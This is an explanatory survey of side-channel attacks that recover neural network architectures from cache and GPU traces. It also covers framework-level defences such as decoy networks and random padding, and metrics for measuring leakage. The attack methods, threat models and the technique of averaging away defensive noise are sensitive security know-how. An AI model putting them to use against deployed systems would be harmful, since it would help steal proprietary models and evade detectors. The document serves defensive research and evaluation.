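# Framework-level defences against side-channel leakage of neural network architecture

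## How a running network reveals its architecture

A neural network's architecture consists of the types, number, order and size of its layers and the connections between them. Designers choose the architecture before training, which then sets the numbers in the layers, called weights. Companies often treat both the architecture and the weights as trade secrets. However, another program on the same processor as the network can measure side effects of its computation, such as which pieces of code have recently passed through the memory cache, and when. Security researchers call such a source of information a side channel. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups showed that side channels can reveal most of a network's architecture, and sometimes all of it.

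Framework-level defences counter this leak by changing what the framework runs, or how. A framework is the software library, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, that takes the description of a network and runs it. A defence may add decoy computations, shuffle or pad the real ones, replace the network with an equivalent one, or alter the compiled code. It needs no new processor and no change to the operating system. Whether it works depends on what an attacker can see, which depends on how the framework runs the network.

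### From layers to function calls

A framework runs a network as a series of operations, such as additions, convolutions (which slide small filters over an image) and pooling steps (which shrink an image by, for example, keeping the largest value in each patch). The framework has a function, usually in C++, for each kind of operation, and it runs the network by calling these functions in the order set by the architecture. In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) counted the calls for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One pass through it takes 53 convolutions, 49 ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), 16 merges (where a shortcut path rejoins the main one) and a few calls of other kinds.

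The series of calls is the same for every input. Two images scaled to the same size go through the same layers, and each layer multiplies matrices of the same dimensions whatever numbers they contain. Hong and colleagues checked this for TensorFlow with a code-coverage tool, which records the lines of a program that run. They varied the inputs and the weights and found that neither changed which lines of the matrix multiplication ran. An attacker who sees only which instructions run therefore learns neither the weights nor the user's data. However, the trace, meaning the time-stamped record of operations or of their hardware effects that an attacker collects, is also the same each time apart from measurement noise. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time* that an attacker seeking the architecture therefore needs to record only one full pass. A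 network that selected its layers according to the input would behave differently, but none of the networks in these experiments does so.

The attacker can conveniently monitor a framework's common core, which sits between the programming interface and the hardware-specific code. The functions that the 2018 team monitored all belong to this core, so it doesn't matter which interface the victim's programmer uses. It may not matter either whether the heavy arithmetic runs on the central processor or on a graphics processor (GPU), because in most frameworks both routes begin with the same C++ function on the central processor, which then selects the hardware. Hong and colleagues argue from this that their attack carries over to victims that use GPUs, after new timing measurements. They base this argument on the source code and report no GPU experiment.

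### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

A processor keeps recently used code and data in a small, fast memory called the cache, which is divided into units called lines. Reading a line from the cache takes noticeably less time than fetching it from main memory. On many processors, all the cores share the outermost level of the cache, called the last-level cache, so programs on different cores, and even in different virtual machines, affect each other's timings.

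Flush+Reload exploits a second kind of sharing. When two programs load the same library, the operating system usually keeps one copy in memory for both, so the attacker can address the same lines of code that the victim executes. The attacker picks a line inside, for example, the convolution function and evicts it from the cache with an ordinary processor instruction. After a short wait, the attacker reads the line again and times the read. The read is fast if the victim has called the function in the meantime, because the call brought the line back into the cache, and slow otherwise. Repeating this for a list of functions produces a log of which function ran when.

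The log contains errors. The attacker misses a call if another program evicts the cache line between the victim's call and the attacker's read, or if the victim makes the call during the reload. A long-running function can register several times, so attackers merge hits that are close together. The 2018 team looked for a pattern in the errors over ten runs, hoping to filter them out, but found none.

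Prime+Probe does not need shared code. Each memory address belongs to one small group of slots in the cache, called a cache set. The attacker gathers its own addresses that belong to the same set as the victim's code and reads them all, which fills the set and displaces the victim's line. After a wait, the attacker reads the same addresses again. If some of them have become slow, another program has used the set, and it was probably the victim. The signal is less direct because any program that uses the set will produce it, and the 2018 team preferred Flush+Reload for its lower noise. However, in *Cache Telepathy*, a preprint on attacks against matrix multiplication, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) found the two techniques equally accurate for their purpose. They also note that turning off the sharing of memory pages between programs defeats Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe.

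Both techniques require a co-located attacker, whose process or virtual machine runs on the same physical machine as the victim. In a cloud, the attacker can try to rent a virtual machine on the right host. Some machine-learning services also let customers upload their own code, which makes a hostile customer hard to tell from an ordinary one. On a personal computer, a browser extension might be enough. The 2018 paper gives the example of a malware author who gets a victim to install one, uses it to learn the architecture of the antivirus program's neural network, and then prepares malware offline that a similar network fails to detect. In this threat model, the attacker has ordinary user privileges, knows the exact version of the victim's framework, and has studied its code beforehand, but does not need to query the network. The two teams behind the three cache attacks described below tested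 each attack on a single machine of their own, not on a commercial cloud service.

### What the trace contains

An attacker can infer the sequence of layers from the order of the library calls, and the number of layers of each type from the number of calls. Most convolutions and fully connected layers are computed by a library routine for general matrix multiplication (GEMM). Larger layers have larger matrices, which take longer to multiply and which GEMM splits into more pieces, so the attacker can estimate a layer's size from the running time and the number of pieces.

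The 2020 paper illustrates this with a toy network of six operations: a convolution, a normalisation, a second convolution, another normalisation, a ReLU, and an addition that closes a shortcut. After some cleaning, the PyTorch trace lists these six operations in order, each with a time stamp. The time from the start of the first convolution to the next operation is 2 million processor cycles, and for the second convolution it is about 3.7 million. The trace also contains ten GEMM calls for the second convolution, which matches its number of channels (the separate feature maps that a layer takes in or puts out). The addition shows that two paths meet, but no call marks where they split, so even this small network leaves ten candidate graphs. Much of the work in the stronger attacks goes into resolving this kind of ambiguity.

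### DeepRecon

DeepRecon, an attack that Hong and colleagues built in 2018, uses Flush+Reload to monitor ten TensorFlow functions. Two mark the start of each query and the updates during training. The other eight correspond to architectural attributes: convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs, two kinds of pooling, merges, biases and the final softmax. With single queries, the attack's error was 2.3 out of 173 attributes on ResNet50 and 1.1 out of 62 on VGG19, an older network without shortcuts.

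These figures come from counts averaged over ten queries, so an overcount in one run can cancel an undercount in another, and a single run may have a larger error. The attack also did worse on some of the thirteen networks that the team tried. It counted about 99 merges in ResNet101, which has 32, and about 63 ReLUs in InceptionV3, which has 76.

The team needed some knowledge of a network's family to reconstruct its architecture from a trace. VGG and ResNet networks consist of standard blocks, so the team used the pooling layers to find the block boundaries, then counted the convolutions in each block and the fully connected layers at the end. In a ResNet, a block with four convolutions is one known type and a block with three is another. An attacker who only wants to know which published network is running needs only the raw counts. The team trained decision trees on 650 observations of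 the thirteen networks. The best tree identified every network correctly, and the average accuracy over the validation rounds was about 90 per cent. The numbers of ReLUs, merges and convolutions were the most informative attributes, and the team's first defences were designed to falsify them.

DeepRecon does not recover layer sizes. It could recover them by also monitoring the matrix multiplication library, but only when the victim computes on the CPU.

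### Sizes from matrix multiplication

Cache Telepathy, the attack by Yan and colleagues, starts from that library. When a framework turns a convolution into a multiplication of two matrices, three dimensions describe the job: the number of filters, the number of positions at which a filter is applied, and the number of input channels times the square of the filter's width. An attacker who learns all three can work out the layer. The library does not multiply large matrices in one go. It cuts them into blocks that fit the cache and works through the blocks in three nested loops, one for each dimension. The block sizes are constants in public source code. For a dimension of length m and a block size P, the loop runs ⌈m/P⌉ times, so counting the rounds gives m to within one block. To count them, the attacker monitors two functions that copy blocks into a buffer and one that multiplies them,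 because these alternate in a pattern that exposes all three loops. Timing supplies the remainder. OpenBLAS, one of the libraries under attack, splits what is left over evenly between the last two rounds, and a round takes time in proportion to its block, which gives, for j rounds,

m ≈ (j − 2) · P + 2 · (t_small / t_normal) · P.

With a block size of 100, five rounds, and a last round that takes three quarters of the usual time, m comes to 300 + 150 = 450. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

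When a dimension is shorter than two blocks, the method gives the attacker only a range, because there is no full-sized round to compare with. For one layer of ResNet-50, the range was 524 to 1,536. The true value, 784, was the only one that gave a whole-number filter width and let each layer's output fit the next layer's input. The attacker can detect shortcuts from timing, since the extra addition lengthens the gap between two multiplications.

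The published version of *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) reports how many architectures remain possible after the attack. With OpenBLAS, the attack cut the number from more than 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for VGG-16, and from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50. In the preprint, Intel's closed-source MKL library was slightly more resistant, leaving 64 and 6,144 candidates respectively, because it handles small matrices specially. With either library, the attacker still has to train the remaining candidates to choose among them. Some of the ambiguity is unavoidable for an attack that only observes multiplications, because a pooling layer and a convolution that skips every second position change the dimensions identically.

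### Reconstructing an unfamiliar network

A company has more reason to hide its own design than its use of ResNet50, which anyone can download. DeepRecon relies on known architecture families, which is a weakness when the target is a custom design. Hong and colleagues meant their 2020 attack to remove this limitation. They targeted MalConv, a hand-made pipeline that prepares program files for a malware detector, and ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program tries out designs automatically.

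The attack has a short online phase, in which the attacker records one trace with Flush+Reload, and a long offline phase. Offline, an algorithm first generates every graph that could have produced the trace, working backwards from the last operation. It attaches an operation with one input to the one before it. For an operation with two inputs, such as an addition, it tries every way of splitting the earlier operations into two branches. The attacker then discards each candidate whose dimensions don't match earlier measurements, made on similar hardware, of how long convolutions of various sizes take and how many GEMM calls they make. For MalConv, 20 candidates remained after the first step and one after the second.

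For a deep network, the first step on its own would produce far too many graphs. The team therefore assumed that the attacker knows the search space, meaning the list of layers the search program could use and the rules for combining them. Networks of this kind repeat a few blocks many times, and in this search space a block has at most nine operations. The algorithm therefore looked for the most frequent sequences of one to nine operations in the trace and combined these blocks into 180,224 candidate graphs. It then eliminated candidates layer by layer. For instance, one layer had 143 GEMM calls, and since channel numbers are nearly always even, it had to have 142 or 144 channels; it had 144. Only one graph remained, and all its connections and sizes were correct.

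The main result, zero error from one trace, holds for two targets, and for the deeper one it depends on the attacker knowing the search space. This is a weaker assumption than knowing the family, but a defender who keeps the search space secret still makes this particular attack harder. The algorithm also assumes that every operation in the trace contributes to the output.

### Reading a GPU

On a GPU, the link between layers and observable events is less direct. The GPU executes small programs called kernels. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) report that one convolution can turn into more than ten kernels, and a typical network into 65 to 1,500. Nvidia's library has seven ways to carry out a convolution and picks one at run time. An attacker who sees only kernels cannot easily tell where one layer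 ends and the next begins.

The finished version of this work, *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), treats the problem as one of speech recognition, because kernels, like speech sounds, are ambiguous on their own and easier to identify in context. A classifier that examined one kernel at a time got about 30 per cent of them wrong. But layers tend to follow one another in common patterns, such as a convolution, then normalisation, then an activation, and the framework launches their kernels in a fixed order. For every kernel, the team recorded how long it ran, how much memory it read and wrote, the ratio of input to output, and how far back in the sequence the data it used had been written. They collected these records from 8,500 randomly generated networks and used them to train a sequence model, keeping a fifth of the networks for validation.

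DeepSniffer measures its results by layer error rate, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered sequence of layers into the true one, divided by the length of the true one. The rate was 0.017 for VGG19, between 0.04 and 0.07 for three ResNets, and 0.144 for a large network from architecture search. Random noise in the measurements had a limited effect, with the average error rate rising from 0.08 to 0.16 as noise grew from 5 to 30 per cent of the signal. DeepSniffer concludes that dummy memory traffic would be a poor defence, and that false dependencies between layers look more promising. The method is weakest on layer sizes, which it only estimates, accepting any set of sizes that fits the constraints.

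The threat model differs from that of the cache attacks. In the stronger of two scenarios, the attacker has physical access to the device and taps the wires between processor, GPU and memory, perhaps to attack every other device that runs the same network. The team only emulated this scenario, reading the GPU's own performance counters instead of probing a bus.

All of these results are now dated, since the experiments used TensorFlow 1.9 and 1.14, PyTorch 1.2 and an Nvidia K40, and processors have also changed. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, observe that the last-level cache in modern Intel Xeon chips is no longer guaranteed to hold a copy of each core's private cache, which weakens attacks through it. More recent work has mostly added to the places from which an attacker can observe a network. Park and colleagues recover architectures from inside enclaves,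 protected memory regions that even the operating system cannot read, and *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes an attack that picks up a GPU's electromagnetic emission from up to six metres away.

### What an architecture is worth without the weights

None of these attacks yields the weights, but owners still have reason to protect an architecture, partly because a good one is expensive to find. It also tends to work on other tasks and data, so a thief can train it afresh. Hong and colleagues compare the 12 processor-hours of their reconstruction with 40,000 GPU-hours for a search from scratch. This comparison favours the attack, because the search that produced ProxylessNAS took 200 GPU-hours. The 40,000 figure is for NASNet, an earlier design whose discovery they count as part of the search.

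The better-documented reason is that knowing an architecture makes other attacks easier. To fool a network they cannot inspect, attackers commonly train a substitute model, find tiny changes to an image that make the substitute misclassify it in a chosen way, and try the altered image on the real target. Hu and colleagues measured how much knowing the architecture helps, using ResNet18 as the victim and a thousand ImageNet pictures. Substitutes from unrelated families succeeded in 14.6 to 25.5 per cent of cases. Substitutes from other members of the ResNet family reached 43 per cent, and those with the extracted architecture reached 75.9 per cent, even though their layer sizes were partly wrong. The experiment covered only one victim network and one method of attack, but the 43 per cent figure suggests that knowing the family alone helps an attacker. A defence that disguises the details but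 leaves the family recognisable may therefore protect less than it seems to.

Yan and colleagues list three other attacks that were originally described for an attacker who already knows the architecture: copying the weights by querying the network, finding out whether a given record was in the training data, and recovering the settings of the training procedure. Many developers take a public pre-trained network and retrain only its last few layers, so an attacker who identifies the public network can download most of the victim's weights.

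### Where a defence can sit

Defenders can stop a cache attack at several levels. Hardware designers can build caches that lock a program's lines in place or fill themselves in random order. The operating system or the cloud provider can give each program its own portion of the cache, switch off page sharing, or refuse to put two customers on one machine. A framework-level defence changes the framework, the libraries under it, or the network and compiled code that they execute, without changing the hardware, the operating system or the cloud service.

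The reasons for defending at the framework level are mainly practical. In their 2018 paper, Hong and colleagues write that hardware and operating-system defences either never came into wide use or remained optional, because they slow the machine down. Two years later the team added that such measures require changes across a cloud provider's whole infrastructure, which a customer with a network to protect cannot make. They also argued that an attacker locked out by a safer cache may find a similar signal elsewhere, and that a defence that changes the computation might protect against that as well. How far this is true depends on the signal, since decoy calls that hide the architecture in a log of function calls may not hide it in measurements of power or electromagnetic emission.

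A framework-level defence leaves the side channel open, and the attacker can record as many runs as they have patience for, whereas a partitioned cache cuts the attacker off from the signal. The defender controls only which operations the framework performs, in what order, and how long each one takes, and most changes to these increase running time or memory use.

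## How protection is measured and what would count as a guarantee

A framework-level defence leaves the side channel open, so its value depends on how much an attacker can still learn. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the protected network and comparing the recovered architecture with the true one. They use several scores for this comparison, none of which is a guarantee of protection.

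### Scoring the recovered architecture

The simplest measure is the number of attributes the attacker gets wrong, such as DeepRecon's 2.3 errors out of 173 on ResNet50. This measure ignores order and connections, so an attacker could count every convolution and merge correctly but still connect them wrongly. Hong and colleagues reported zero error for their 2020 attack on two other measures. The first is graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn the recovered graph of operations into the true one, where each change adds, removes or relabels an operation or a connection. The second, used for layer sizes, is ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true values.

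Relative errors are more common in tests of defences. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, present a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one, and they score it with two such measures. One is the layer error rate (LER), which DeepSniffer also used:

LER = ED(L, L*) / |L*|,

where L is the recovered layer sequence, L* is the original one, |L*| is its length, and ED, the edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. On ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, the edit distance was 44, so the LER was 44/18 ≈ 2.44.

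An LER can exceed 1 only if the attacker reports more layers than the network has. An empty list would score exactly 1, because it is 18 insertions away from the true 18-layer sequence. Edit distance never exceeds the length of the longer sequence, so the recovered sequence here had at least 44 layers. LERs are also hard to compare between networks because they are divided by the true number of layers. The same 44 edits on a 50-layer network would give an LER of only 0.88, and the team notes that its shallow networks score higher than its deep ones for this reason.

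The dimension error rate (DER) does the same job for the size of one layer. If the layer really has c* input and j* output channels, and the attacker reads c and j, then

DER = |c − c*| / c* + |j − j*| / j*.

In the team's example, the attacker estimates that a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 207 and 93. The input term is 143/64 ≈ 2.23, the output term is 35/128 ≈ 0.27, and the DER is about 2.51. Underestimating a channel count can add at most 1 to its term, while overestimating can add any amount, so a defence scores better by making layers look larger rather than smaller. The measure leaves out filter width and stride. It also does not account for whether the attacker notices that something is wrong. Designers nearly always choose even numbers of channels, so 207 and 93 would make a careful attacker suspicious.

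Neither rate measures how useful the recovered architecture is to an attacker. An evaluator can test this by training a substitute model on that architecture and measuring its accuracy, or its usefulness for fooling the victim model, as Hu and colleagues did. A rewritten network can represent everything the original could, so an attacker who copies it, including its redundant layers, may be able to train it to much the same accuracy. For this reason ObfuNAS, a later defence, aims to lower the substitute's accuracy instead of raising the LER. Li, He and colleagues left such tests to future work. The tests take a lot of compute because each needs a full training run, and the results depend on the data and training procedure as well as the architecture.

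### What a high error rate leaves open

The LER compares the attacker's answer with the original network, not with the obfuscated architecture that ran, so an attacker who reads the obfuscated architecture perfectly still gets a high LER. The score combines how much the obfuscation changed the network with how badly the attacker misread the result. This matters because an attacker can try to reverse the obfuscation. In the ResNet-18 example, the recovered sequence could have had from 44 to 62 layers. If it had 62, it contained all 18 real layers in the right order, plus 44 inserted ones. An attacker who learned to recognise the inserted layers could delete them and reduce the LER to zero. Deletion alone would achieve less if the tool had also split or replaced the real layers.

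The score also depends on the attacker. Li, He and colleagues trained sequence models like DeepSniffer's on traces from 6,000 randomly generated networks for each of two image sizes. A genetic algorithm then selected the combinations of rewrites that most increased these models' errors within a time budget. The published LERs come from the same models, so they measure the defence only against attackers it was tuned to defeat. An attacker who trains on rewritten networks may do much better. The test was strict in another respect, because the attacker received exact readings from Nvidia's profiling tool, whereas a real attacker's readings would be noisy.

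An LER on a defended network means little without the same attacker's LER on the undefended one, because some attackers make many errors even without a defence. On ImageNet-sized networks, an attack model given only the running time of each operation had an LER of 0.18 to 0.30 before any obfuscation, compared with at most 0.004 for one also given memory traffic and cache counters. The team therefore used only three of the strongest attack models to judge its larger networks.

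Protection also depends on how many traces the attacker records. If the defender rewrites the network only once, a second trace adds little. Random padding and decoys, however, change the trace on each run, and Hong and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an attacker could cancel this noise by combining several runs. An error rate measured from a single trace doesn't show how well these defences would resist such an attack.

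### Three levels of claim

The weakest claim a defender can make is that one known attack fails. High LERs and DERs support claims of this kind, but a better attack can make those results irrelevant even if the original experiment was correct.

A stronger claim is that no attacker in a stated class can exceed a stated accuracy. The defender has to specify what these attackers can measure, how many runs they can record and what they know beforehand. For example, the class could be all attackers who see one log of function calls and know how the defence works. If the class does not limit how they analyse the log, better machine learning cannot invalidate the claim.

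The strongest claim is that the trace carries no information about the architecture, which security researchers call oblivious execution. Let A be a set of architectures and T the trace. Execution is oblivious over A if, for any two architectures a and b in A and every possible trace t,

Pr[T = t | a] = Pr[T = t | b].

If the system is deterministic, every network in the set must give the same trace. If it is randomised, each possible trace must have the same probability for every network in the set. An attacker then learns nothing about which of these networks is running from one trace, or from many traces if the runs are independent, however they analyse them.

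The claim covers only the set of networks and the kind of trace named in the definition. A framework that ran all ResNets identically could still reveal that a network is not a VGG, and identical logs of function calls do not rule out a leak through power consumption. Oblivious execution also takes extra computation, because a small network has to look like the largest one in the set. Zewe (2023), in *MIT researchers devise a way to evaluate cybersecurity methods*, writes that complete protection against side channels takes too much computation for many real systems. Engineers therefore often settle for partial protection and need a way to measure it.

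### Bounding what a trace can reveal

Deutsch, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Metior*, describe a method from MIT that supports claims about a class of attackers. It uses a quantity called maximal leakage, which measures how much an observation can improve an attacker's guess compared with a blind one. For a secret x and an observation y, the leakage in bits is

log₂ Σ_y max_x Pr[y | x].

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) defines maximal leakage as the largest advantage an attacker can gain, and proves that it can be calculated with a simple formula. For each possible observation, the evaluator takes its probability under the secret that makes it most likely, then adds up these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum to get the leakage in bits. If execution is oblivious, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. Suppose instead that there are two architectures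 and two possible traces, and that each architecture gives its own typical trace three times out of four. The sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and the leakage is about 0.58 bits. An attacker whose blind guess is right half the time can then be right at most 1.5 times as often, or 75 per cent of the time.

An older measure, mutual information, requires the evaluator to know how likely each secret is. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) points out that mutual information can be smaller than maximal leakage by an arbitrarily large factor. This gap alone doesn't show whether mutual information understates the leak or maximal leakage overstates it.

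To apply the method, the evaluator lists the possible secrets and works out the victim's memory access pattern for each. The evaluator then simulates the defence thousands of times to measure how often each observation follows each pattern, and repeats this for different attack strategies, looking for the one that leaks most. In a small example, a program uses either one or two cache lines, depending on its secret, and the cache evicts lines at random. An attacker who checks one line gains about 0.25 bits, and an attacker who checks four gains 0.55 bits.

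Deutsch and colleagues also used the method on Camouflage, a hardware scheme that delays a program's memory requests and adds fake ones until the gaps between them fit a chosen distribution. The victim program processed one of 64 private documents, so a complete leak would be six bits. When all the gaps had the same length, the leakage was zero. When 18 of every 20 gaps lasted 250 cycles and the other two lasted 300, the leakage was 4.5 bits, which raises the chance of guessing the document from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 3. The gaps had the right distribution, but their order depended on the document, and Camouflage's original evaluation had ignored the order. A framework that padded its operations to a fixed mix of running times could fail in the same way.

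Unlike the LER, maximal leakage accounts for every possible way of analysing the observations, but it covers only the ways of collecting them that the evaluator has tried. Figures for different sets of secrets are also not comparable. One bit of leakage fully reveals which of two networks is running, but with 64 possible networks it only improves a blind guess from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32. In addition, n independent runs can leak up to n times as much as one, until the attacker knows the secret. A low figure for one trace is therefore weak evidence that a network is protected if a company runs it for months.

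### How many failed attacks are enough

A defender who claims only that a known attack fails still has to decide how many failures are convincing. Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, approach this with a method for testing systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. The evaluator needs no mathematical model of the processor. They run the attack N times, record each attempt as a success or a failure, and calculate how confident they can be that the true success rate is below some threshold F. If every attempt fails, the confidence is

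1 − (1 − F)^N.

By this formula, an evaluator needs to see an attack fail 29 times in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 10 per cent, 59 times for a threshold of 5 per cent, and 299 times for 1 per cent. (The paper gives 28, 58 and 298, which fall just short.) If a defence rewrites a network only once, repeated runs on that network are not independent attempts, so the evaluator would need that many different networks. Li, He and colleagues tested their disguised layer sequences on seven networks. Even if the attack had clearly failed on all seven, and they had been picked at random, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate was below 35 per cent.

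The method can also relate the amount of obfuscation to the attacker's accuracy. Processors guess which way a program will branch, start work early, and undo the work if the guess was wrong. In one case study, the attacker infers each bit of a 1,000-bit secret from how long the undoing takes. Padding every case to the same duration would hide the difference but slow standard benchmarks by 22 to 73 per cent, so Li, Crowley and colleagues tried padding only a random fraction of cases. With 10 per cent padded, the attacker's median accuracy was between 81 and 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 per cent padded, it was between 69 and 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The slowdown grew in proportion to the padding, so accepting half the full slowdown still left the attacker right about 70 per cent of the time.

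In another case study, a Prime+Probe attacker tried to recover an encryption key. The attacker needed about 4,000 rounds for a 90 per cent chance of success with a predictable cache, and nearly 24,000 with a partly random one. The extra time helps the owner of a key, who can change it before the attacker has finished, but the owner of a network can't regularly change its architecture.

Li, Crowley and colleagues assume that the attacker follows a fixed strategy. Their method therefore quantifies the uncertainty in the claim that a known attack fails, and they make no claim about unknown attacks.

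### Application to deep learning frameworks

Both methods come from research on processors, and both teams tested them on simulated hardware, not on deep learning frameworks. Deutsch and colleagues analysed programs that carry out encryption and compare documents, and they mention the number of layers in a model only as an example of a secret. No published work appears to apply either method to a framework-level defence. An evaluator could in principle treat a set of architectures as the secrets and the traces as the observations, but this would be difficult in practice because the number of possible architectures is enormous and each trace contains many events.

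Researchers use simpler statistical tests on neural networks, but in at least one case the aim is to find leaks of weights rather than architecture. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack in which the attacker collects one set of traces with fixed values and another with random ones, compares them point by point with a t-test, and marks the points where the statistic exceeds 4.5 in absolute value. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) is also about leakage tests for neural networks. A test of this kind could refute a claim of oblivious execution by finding a difference between the traces of two architectures. Finding no difference would not prove that the distributions are equal or limit what a different test might find.

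### Overheads with different denominators

Published latency overheads are also hard to compare, because some refer to one operation, some to one layer and some to the whole model. In *NeurObfuscator*, a convolution takes 38 to 49 per cent longer when split into four, and 70 to 130 per cent longer when a redundant convolution is added beside it. The reported overhead for the whole model is 2 per cent, because the tool changes only selected layers. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the network's running time and its own time increases by a fraction s, the network's running time increases by f × s. An operation that takes up 1 per cent of the running time therefore adds 1.3 per cent to the total if it takes 130 per cent longer, but the same slowdown in every layer would more than double the total.

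Even two overheads of 2 per cent may have different baselines. The figure for ResNet-18's disguised layer sequence applies to the whole network. The paper describes the figure for the layer with 64 and 128 channels as an increase in that layer's latency in one place and as an increase in inference latency in another. The first reading is more likely, since the user sets this budget layer by layer. Protecting one layer would then add much less than 2 per cent to the network's running time, and protecting them all would add about 2 per cent. The team tested the sequence and size disguises separately and does not report the overhead for a network that uses both.

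Percentage overhead also depends on the baseline. Li, He and colleagues compare their networks with versions compiled by TVM, which merges neighbouring operations to save time. The same number of extra milliseconds would be a smaller percentage of the running time of a slower, uncompiled network. Latency is also only part of the overhead, because a defence that runs decoys on idle processor cores may hardly delay the answer while using much more of the machine's processing capacity.

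## Adding noise at run time with decoy networks and random padding

An attacker using Flush+Reload can tell that some program has called a function in the shared library, but not which program. A defender can therefore run a second program that calls the same functions, so that the attacker's trace mixes real operations with irrelevant ones. The defender can also add random amounts of useless work to the real operations, which obscures their running times. Both measures add noise to the trace without changing the network, so their value depends on how much of the noise an attacker can remove.

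### Decoys beside ResNet50

Hong and colleagues tested decoys in their 2018 paper. While one process ran ResNet50, a second process used the same TensorFlow library to train a very small network called a TinyNet. They tried three TinyNets: a single convolution, a convolution with a ReLU, and two convolutions with two ReLUs and a merge. They then ran DeepRecon and averaged its counts of the eight attributes.

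| | True value | No decoy | 1 convolution | 1 convolution, 1 ReLU | 2 convolutions, 2 ReLUs, 1 merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 53 | 54.5 | 368.8 | 360.0 | 414.6 |
| ReLUs | 49 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 394.0 | 715.1 |
| Merges | 16 | 16.0 | 687.8 | 676.0 | 782.3 |
| Biases | 50 | 49.8 | 347.8 | 350.8 | 468.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
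| Max pooling | 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Average pooling | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total error | | 2.9 | 1,282 | 1,612 | 2,211 |
| Time (seconds) | | 17.88 | 23.79 | 23.85 | 26.26 |

The total error, the sum of the differences between the observed and true counts, rose from 2.9 to between 1,282 and 2,211. The defender can partly choose which counts to falsify. Adding a ReLU to the first decoy raised the ReLU count from 47 to 394 and took almost no extra time. But the merge count rose to nearly 700 even with decoys that contained no merge. The function that DeepRecon monitors for merges belongs to TensorFlow's code for element-by-element arithmetic, which training probably also uses.

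These errors show that DeepRecon fails if the attacker assumes its counts are correct, but not how well an attacker who expects decoys would do. The error has no upper limit, so a count that is off by 600 is not necessarily more confusing than one that is off by 60. An attacker who sees 369 convolutions and one pooling layer of each kind would suspect a decoy.

The running time rose by 33 to 47 per cent, or 5.91 to 8.38 seconds per inference. Hong and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it might be too slow for a service that has to answer quickly. The 18-second baseline is also odd, because ResNet50 normally needs far less time for one image, even on a laptop processor like the one in this test. The measurement probably covered more than the forward pass, so the overhead on the forward pass alone could be quite different.

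### What the decoys left visible

The counts of fully connected, softmax and pooling layers stayed almost correct because a decoy hides only the functions it calls, and the decoys contained no such layers. With the single-convolution decoy, the ReLU count was also within two of the true value.

An attacker can learn a lot from these counts. When the team trained decision trees to recognise a network's family, the two kinds of pooling were the third and fourth most informative attributes, after ReLUs and convolutions. A count of one max-pooling layer rules out VGG19, which has five. DeepRecon also uses pooling layers to find the boundaries between blocks. The experiment measured errors in the counts but did not test whether a decision tree trained on traces with decoys could still recognise the network.

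An attacker could also detect the decoys, because the TinyNets were training while ResNet50 was making predictions. One of the functions on DeepRecon's list runs only when a network updates its weights. An attacker who sees a call to it during what should be pure inference can tell that another network is running, and can use the call's timing to tell when the decoy is active. A decoy that only made predictions would avoid this.

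### Random padding of matrices

Decoys in a separate process don't change how much work the real layers do. In 2020, Hong and colleagues also proposed random padding to hide the layer sizes, which their attack estimates from the time and number of matrix multiplications. The framework would enlarge the matrices by a random amount before multiplying them, fill the new rows and columns with zeros, and cut the result back to its proper size.

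Suppose a layer multiplies an m × k matrix A by a k × n matrix B. The framework adds a rows and c columns of zeros to A, and c rows and b columns of zeros to B. The product of the enlarged matrices has m + a rows and n + b columns. Its top left corner is exactly AB and everything else is zero, so the framework keeps the corner and discards the rest. The c extra columns and rows in the middle need no trimming because they only add zeros to each sum. The output is therefore unchanged, but the amount of arithmetic grows by a factor of

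(m + a)(k + c)(n + b) / (mkn).

If the framework increases each of the three matrix dimensions by 10 per cent, the multiplication takes about a third longer (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), plus the time needed to copy the matrices into larger ones.

Padding leaves the order and types of the operations visible, and it may not hide all the sizes. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, so the framework makes about one GEMM call per channel. The 2020 attack counted these calls to find the layer with 144 channels. Larger matrices would make each call slower, but the number of calls would stay the same unless the framework also added dummy channels.

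The 2020 paper proposes random padding, parallel decoys and two other defences without measuring any of them. The team expects padding to prevent exact reconstruction only if the attacker sees a single query.

### Averages and minimums

In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) give a general argument against this kind of noise. The attacker observes X + N, where X is the true quantity and N is the noise. X is the same in every run because the layer doesn't change, so repeated runs reveal the distribution of N. If the mean or minimum of N is zero, the mean or minimum of the observations is X. If it is another constant, the attacker subtracts it.

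Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has 256 channels, the framework adds between 0 and 50 dummy channels at random on each run, and the attacker can read the padded size exactly. The readings average 281 channels, with a standard deviation of about 14.7. If the attacker averages N runs, the uncertainty of that average is 14.7/√N, which is about 1.5 channels after 100 runs and 0.5 after 870. The attacker then subtracts the average padding of 25 and rounds to the nearest even number, since channel numbers are nearly always even. After 870 runs, the result is correct about 95 per cent of the time.

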